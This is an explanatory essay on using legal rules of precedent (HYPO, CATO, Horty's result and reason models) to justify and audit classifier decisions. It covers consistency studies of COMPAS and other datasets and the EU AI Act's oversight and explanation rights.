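Writing an opinion constrains a judge most when the reason in it will apply to other people. Suppose Horvat appeals first, and a sympathetic court reverses the conviction on the ground that the law requires specific direction. If Vuković appeals next, the same ground covers that case. To affirm Vuković's conviction, the court would have to overrule its earlier decision or find a legally relevant difference between the two generals. Differences in nationality or remorse would not count.

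The experiments couldn't test this effect, because each judge decided only one appeal. They may therefore exaggerate how differently a real court would treat the two generals because of sympathy. But precedent wouldn't remove the influence of sympathy. If Vuković's appeal came first, the court might reject the requirement out of dislike for him, and that ruling would count against Horvat. The two men would be treated equally, but under a rule that depended on whose appeal came first.

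The constraint also depends on the court stating a reason definite enough to apply again. If the first court said only that Horvat's case resembled some earlier acquittal, nobody could tell whether Vuković's did too. A ProtoPNet display likewise doesn't specify how the images are alike, so a user can't check whether the network applies the same standard to the next bird.

In court, opponents have a strong motive to do that checking. The losing side can look for earlier cases that went the other way and ask the court to explain the difference. In the war-crimes experiment, the defence argued that the precedent for affirming didn't apply because the earlier defendant had helped members of his own army and was at the scene of the crimes. The prosecution argued that specific direction came up only in passing in the opposing precedent. Judges used both sides' arguments in their explanations.

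These arguments did not prevent the large gap between the defendants in 2016. Opponents can show that a judge could read a precedent in two ways, but not that the judge chose one reading out of sympathy. The usefulness of these arguments also depends on access to published decisions and a lawyer with the time and skill to search them. Without one, a party may never learn of the case that would have exposed a weak analogy.

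The last safeguard is review by a higher court. Lower-court judges know that if they ignore a binding precedent, the losing side may appeal and a higher court can reverse them. The judges in the experiments faced no such risk, since their answers were anonymous and nobody could appeal. Spamann and colleagues give the threat of reversal as one reason lower courts follow the same-sex marriage decision so consistently, and add that it also matters that everyone agrees on what the decision stands for. A reviewing court has less to enforce when a precedent has several reasonable readings, and no court reviews the highest court.

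Higher courts are also better at catching bad arguments than hidden motives. They normally review one opinion at a time, and either of the opposing interpretations of the precedent in Horvat's case could survive that review. Spamann and Klöhn could see the influence of sympathy only by comparing many judges' decisions about two defendants whose cases were legally the same.

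## Rules of precedent as a test for classifiers

A program could compare all of a classifier's thousands of decisions, much as the experimenters compared the judges' decisions, if it had a precise rule for when one decision requires another. Research on AI and law supplies such rules. The field began in the 1980s with programs that imitated how lawyers argue from past cases, and researchers now use some of its methods to check and justify classifiers' outputs.

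### Arguing from factors

The most influential early program was HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. It used 33 past cases to generate arguments about US trade secrets law, under which a company can sue someone for misusing its confidential information. Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy* that everyday similarity was no help in comparing the cases. In one famous line of decisions, courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car because all were dangerous but not visibly so.

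HYPO therefore compared cases only along 13 dimensions. A dimension is a legally relevant aspect of a case that can favour one side to varying degrees. For example, the more outsiders the plaintiff has told about the secret, the better for the defendant.

An argument in HYPO has three steps. One side cites a past case that it wants the court to follow. The other side distinguishes that case or cites a counterexample with the opposite outcome. The first side then tries to answer these objections. In a dispute about rivets, HYPO supported the plaintiff with a case that shared three dimensions with the new one. The defendant could reply that this plaintiff, unlike the earlier one, had disclosed secrets to outsiders, and could cite two cases that defendants had won.

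Vincent Aleven and Ashley's later program, CATO, replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is a fact that favours one side and is either present or absent in a case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side. Bribing the plaintiff's employee is a factor for the plaintiff, and a product that competitors could take apart and copy is a factor for the defendant.

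CATO can also downplay a difference. If the defendant deceived the plaintiff in the earlier case but bribed an employee in the new one, the plaintiff can argue that bribery takes the place of deception, since both are improper ways to get a secret. CATO groups its factors under more general headings, and one factor can replace another only if they share a heading.

Both programs produce arguments for each side. Neither has a rule for when a precedent settles a new case.

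### Two models of constraint

The philosopher John Horty proposed two such rules, the result model and the reason model. Suppose the plaintiff won the precedent.

- In the result model, the plaintiff must also win the new case if it has every plaintiff factor that was in the precedent and no defendant factor that was absent from it.
- In the reason model, the precedent also records which plaintiff factors the court gave as its reason. The plaintiff must win the new case if it has all the factors in that reason and no defendant factor that was absent from the precedent.

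The same rules apply in reverse when the defendant won. Both use a fortiori reasoning, which means that if a side won with a weaker case, it must also win with a stronger one. The recorded reason serves as the ratio decidendi, the binding part of a decision.

Suppose a precedent has factors p1 and p2 for the plaintiff and d1 for the defendant, and the plaintiff won because of p1. The table shows what this precedent requires in three new cases.

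| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2, p3, d1 | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| p1, p3, d1 | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| p1, d1, d2 | Open | Open |

The case with p1, p2, p3 and d1 is the precedent with an extra factor for the plaintiff, so both models require the same outcome as in the precedent. The case with p1, p3 and d1 lacks p2. The result model doesn't require the same outcome here, because p2 might have been decisive in the precedent and nothing establishes that p3 is as strong. The reason model still requires it, because the court has already said that p1 was enough to outweigh d1.

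In the case with p1, d1 and d2, the court can distinguish the precedent because d2 is new. If it decides for the defendant, its reason must include d2, because a ruling based on d1 alone would mean that d1 outweighs p1, and the precedent established the opposite. A ruling based on d2 alone would itself become a precedent. In the reason model, the defendant must then win any later case whose only factors are p1 and d2.

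A set of decisions is consistent if no decision goes against an outcome that another one requires. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove that, under the result model of precedent, a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier could reproduce all of them without ever turning against a side because its case became stronger. Checking precedents for consistency therefore means checking that more evidence for an answer never counts against it.

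### Justifying a classifier's answer

A training set resembles a body of case law, since each record contains facts and an outcome. The records rarely include a reason for the outcome, so researchers who apply these rules to classifiers mostly use the result model. They also bring back dimensions, because many features are numbers. Suppose youth and prior offences both count towards a high risk of reoffending. If a 30-year-old with five prior offences is high-risk, a 24-year-old with ten must be high-risk too.

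*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) uses these rules to justify a classifier's answer by citing a training case. Its example comes from trade secrets law.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | Deception, security measures | Available elsewhere, told to outsiders | Plaintiff won |
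| Precedent 2 | Bribery | Available elsewhere, told to outsiders | Defendant won |
| New case | Bribery, security measures | Easy to copy, told to outsiders | Classifier answers "plaintiff" |

Neither precedent settles the new case. The explanation cites precedent 1 and lists two differences: the new case involves no deception, and its product is easy to copy. It then treats bribery as a substitute for deception, and being easy to copy as much like being available elsewhere. With those two substitutions, precedent 1 has the same factors as the new case and requires the plaintiff to win. A user can dispute the answer by rejecting either substitution.

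Sometimes the precedents require the opposite of the classifier's answer. The explanation then shows that nobody can justify the answer without making the set of cases inconsistent. This helps someone overseeing the classifier find possible errors, although the error could be in the precedents instead.

The existence of such an explanation is not evidence that the answer is right. Prakken and Ratsma prove that their method can defend any answer as long as the training data include a suitable case to cite, because it can assume that an awkward difference doesn't matter. If the classifier had answered "defendant", the program could have cited precedent 2 and assumed that being easy to copy replaces being available elsewhere, and that the plaintiff's security measures make no difference. The user learns from the assumptions, so someone has to judge whether they are reasonable.

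Bench-Capon objects that the method leaves too much of this judgment to the user. Alongside the sensible replies in the example, it generates poor ones, such as that the lack of deception doesn't matter because the information was no longer available elsewhere. These two facts concern different questions: how the defendant got the information, and whether it was secret. Bench-Capon would organise the explanation around such questions. Nobody disputes that bribery is an improper way to get a secret, so the explanation could leave out the difference between bribery and deception, and the user could concentrate on whether the information still counted as secret.

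### A closed box

These explanations treat the classifier as a closed box. Prakken and Ratsma's program uses the training data and the classifier's answer, but nothing about the steps in between. They say that it shows under which assumptions someone could justify the decision, not how the classifier reached it. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) describe such methods in the same way.

Two classifiers that work in entirely different ways will get the same explanation whenever they give the same answer. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses people because of their postcode, but the explanation program's list of factors includes only income and debt. The program will justify each refusal by those two factors. As with a judicial opinion, the justification might be sound, but it would not report what caused the refusal.

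A model can also use past cases to make the decision itself. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, test a model that starts from a default answer. A past case with the opposite outcome overrides the default if the new case has all of the past case's features, and a more specific past case can override that one. The model was 66.3 per cent accurate at predicting whether defendants would reoffend, compared with 67.5 per cent for a decision tree using the same information. It computes its answer from the past cases, so citing them describes how it decided. For an existing classifier that works differently, the rules of precedent can only test and justify the answers.

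### How consistent real data are

A training set should be reasonably consistent if it is to serve as a body of precedents. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) measured the consistency of several datasets, counting a record as inconsistent if another record required the opposite outcome.

They first had to decide which outcome each feature favours. They set these directions statistically, using either each feature's correlation with the outcome or logistic regression, which analyses all the features together.

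| Records | Source of the outcomes | Number | Consistent, correlation (%) | Consistent, regression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone customers | Fictional company | 7,010 | 59.2 | 95.6 |
| University applicants | Partly invented | 500 | 80.2 | 91.2 |
| Mushrooms | Hypothetical samples | 8,124 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Defendants | Whether they reoffended | 5,873 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Defendants, relabelled | Simple rule | 907 | 100 | 100 |
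| Welfare applicants | Invented rule | 99,988 | 71.1 | 48.5 |

Only the 5,873 defendants are real people with real outcomes, and their records are by far the least consistent. The defendants come from a Florida county that used COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending. The outcome is whether each person reoffended within two years, not what COMPAS predicted.

A few unusual people caused most of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend. By the rules of precedent, nobody with a lower risk on every feature should have reoffended either, but 1,765 such people did. Another was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did reoffend, which put her in conflict with 2,296 people who had a higher risk on every feature but did not reoffend.

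van Woerkom and colleagues point out that this is to be expected, because people who reoffend are not following a precedent. When they relabelled a simplified version of the records with a sensible rule based on age and prior offences, the records became fully consistent. The rules of precedent therefore suit records of decisions better than records of events. A lender's past approvals and refusals can bind its later ones, but one borrower's failure to repay doesn't oblige anyone else to default.

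### Checking a program's own decisions

*A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applies the rules to COMPAS's own decisions, extending the result model to handle scores as well as yes-or-no outcomes. The program's risk scores were between 0 and 14 per cent consistent, depending on the kind of score and how the researchers set the directions. The researchers attribute the low consistency mainly to missing information. COMPAS uses facts that the public data leave out, such as drug problems, so one defendant may look less risky than another only because the relevant difference isn't recorded.

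COMPAS also recommends how closely to supervise each defendant, on a scale from 1 to 4. This recommendation depends mainly on the risk scores, which the data do include. With the raw scores and directions the researchers set by hand, 84 per cent of the recommendations were consistent. One of the conflicts involved two men:

| Defendant | Risk of missing court | Risk of reoffending | Risk of violence | Supervision level |
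|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 | 0.11 | −1.21 | 4 |
| Y | 21 | 0.14 | −0.95 | 3 |

X has a lower risk on all three scores but a stricter recommendation. Anyone can see the conflict between these two decisions without knowing how COMPAS works or whether either man later reoffended.

The data also include each score on a simpler scale from 1 to 10, and on this scale the recommendations were 100 per cent consistent. That should have been impossible, because converting scores to a coarser scale can make different scores equal but should never reverse their order, so it should not remove a conflict. The researchers found that X's 0.11 had become an 8 while Y's higher score of 0.14 had become a 7. As far as they know, nobody had noticed this fault before, although many studies had examined the data.

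The check could not identify the cause. Someone may have converted the scores wrongly or entered them under the wrong names, or the COMPAS scales may have changed over the years. The rules of precedent can show that two decisions are inconsistent, but someone still has to investigate which is wrong and why.

### Reading a consistency figure

A low consistency figure doesn't mean that most decisions are wrong. Suppose a lender approves 99 applicants and refuses one who is stronger than all of them on every feature. Each approval conflicts with the refusal, so all 100 decisions count as inconsistent and the figure is 0 per cent. Reversing the one refusal would raise the figure to 100 per cent.

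A high consistency figure can also be misleading. If one applicant has a higher income and the other has less debt, neither decision constrains the other. If every pair of applicants were like this, the lender could decide at random and still be perfectly consistent. Such pairs become more common as the number of features grows.

For the telephone customer records, consistency rose from 59.2 to 95.6 per cent when regression rather than correlation set the directions. Van Woerkom and colleagues take the increase as a sign that regression works better. But with regression, 6,009 of the 7,010 records had no other record that required their outcome, compared with 1,259 with correlation. Part of the improvement may again have come from having fewer records to conflict with. A consistency figure is therefore more informative when reported with the number of decisions that had a precedent.

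### What a cited case commits a classifier to

Under the rules of precedent, a court that cites a past case makes a commitment, and others can see if a later decision breaks it. A ProtoPNet display involves no such commitment because it doesn't specify how the images it shows are alike.

Suppose a lender approves Ben, citing his income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000. It later refuses Ana, who earns £35,000 and owes £5,000. If income and debt are the only listed factors, Ben's approval is a precedent for approving Ana, who earns more and owes less. The lender has to approve Ana, withdraw Ben's approval as a precedent, or name a relevant difference. If it names one, such as a missed payment, that difference becomes part of the record and constrains its decisions about other people.

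A past decision commits the decision-maker in later cases because each feature has a direction, with better eyesight, for example, favouring approval. A measure of distance has no such direction. *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) draws this contrast for the Dutch office that decides whether people are fit to drive. Standard case-based programs find the numerically closest past case and suggest its outcome. Suppose the office has approved a driver with fairly poor eyesight. An applicant with excellent eyesight has a stronger claim to a licence, despite being numerically far from that driver. The approval doesn't settle the application of someone with slightly worse eyesight, even though the two cases are numerically close.

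A program can search all of a classifier's past decisions for pairs that conflict under the agreed rules of precedent, and send each pair to a person. Reviewing a pair is easier than judging a single decision without knowing the right answer, because the reviewer already knows that the two decisions can't both be right under those rules.

### When the rules don't fit

The check needs named factors with known directions, but some features have no fixed direction. In the welfare data, a pensioner can claim the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be within a certain distance if the spouse is an in-patient and beyond it if the spouse is an out-patient, so neither a short nor a long distance favours the claim by itself. The two statistical methods assigned distance opposite directions, almost by chance, and this was the main reason the figures differed. When van Woerkom and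 colleagues removed the features without a fixed direction and adjusted the rule to match, the data became fully consistent.

Prakken and Ratsma give blood pressure as another example, since both very high and very low readings can indicate disease. The rules also assume that factors work independently. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. A classifier that correctly learned such a combination would appear to break the rules.

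Raw images have no factors, because neither a brighter pixel nor a larger value at one position in a backbone's vector favours "malignant" over "benign". Similarity scores do favour one class or another, but using them as factors would achieve little. In the two-class worked example of ProtoPNet, if a photograph matched A's prototypes better and B's worse than an earlier photograph classed as A, the arithmetic of the last layer would guarantee that it was classed as A too. A check against precedent could therefore never fail, even if every score depended on the background.

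Applying the rules to images requires first turning each picture into named findings, such as "irregular border", which a radiologist or a model with concept-labelled prototypes could do. The check begins only after that step, so if a network reported a smooth border whenever it detected a plaster beside the mole, its decisions could still all be consistent with precedent.

### Consistent but wrong

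The rules of precedent compare a classifier's decisions with each other, so they can't detect an error that affects all of them equally. A classifier that refuses every loan, or requires twice the income it should from every applicant, never breaks its own precedents. Detecting such an error requires comparing the decisions with the right answers or with precedents from a trustworthy source.

Choosing which way each factor counts can also build a bias into the test. In the COMPAS analysis, being male counted towards a higher risk. If the program rated a woman high-risk, the rules therefore required at least as high a rating for a man with the same record. A program that treated men more harshly just for being men would pass this check. The rules assume that sex should count, but whether it should is a legal and moral question.

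Good precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a new case in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires a decision for the defendant. Such conflicts occur in real case law, and *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) resolves them using the rank of each court and the order of the decisions. An organisation that checks a classifier would need similar rules, for example on whether a senior reviewer's correction outweighs the earlier decisions it contradicts.

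### The right to explanation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some decisions made with AI to be open to oversight and explanation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

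Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if an organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

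This right covers most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. Many medical image classifiers count as high-risk under a different part of the Act because they are medical devices, so Article 86 doesn't usually cover them.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 14 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until no later than December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it would also have delayed the rules that define high-risk systems, on which Article 86 relies. Whether a provider already has to comply with Article 14 depends on the outcome of this proposal.

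Searching for broken precedents would help with noticing anomalies, one of the tasks in Article 14. It would help less with understanding a system's limits, because a closed-box method doesn't reveal which features the system relies on.

Under Article 86, a cited precedent could help explain the main elements of a decision, since it shows which facts the organisation treats as favourable and how an earlier applicant with similar facts fared. It could not explain the AI system's role. If the lender in the postcode example sent a letter that cited only income and debt, it would mislead the applicant about both the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

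Precedents may be more useful for contesting a decision than for explaining it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by automated means. An applicant like Ana could argue that the lender approved someone with a weaker application, without knowing how the classifier works. But she would need to know about Ben, and lenders don't publish their customers' finances the way courts publish judgments. An auditor or regulator with access to the records could make the comparison for her.
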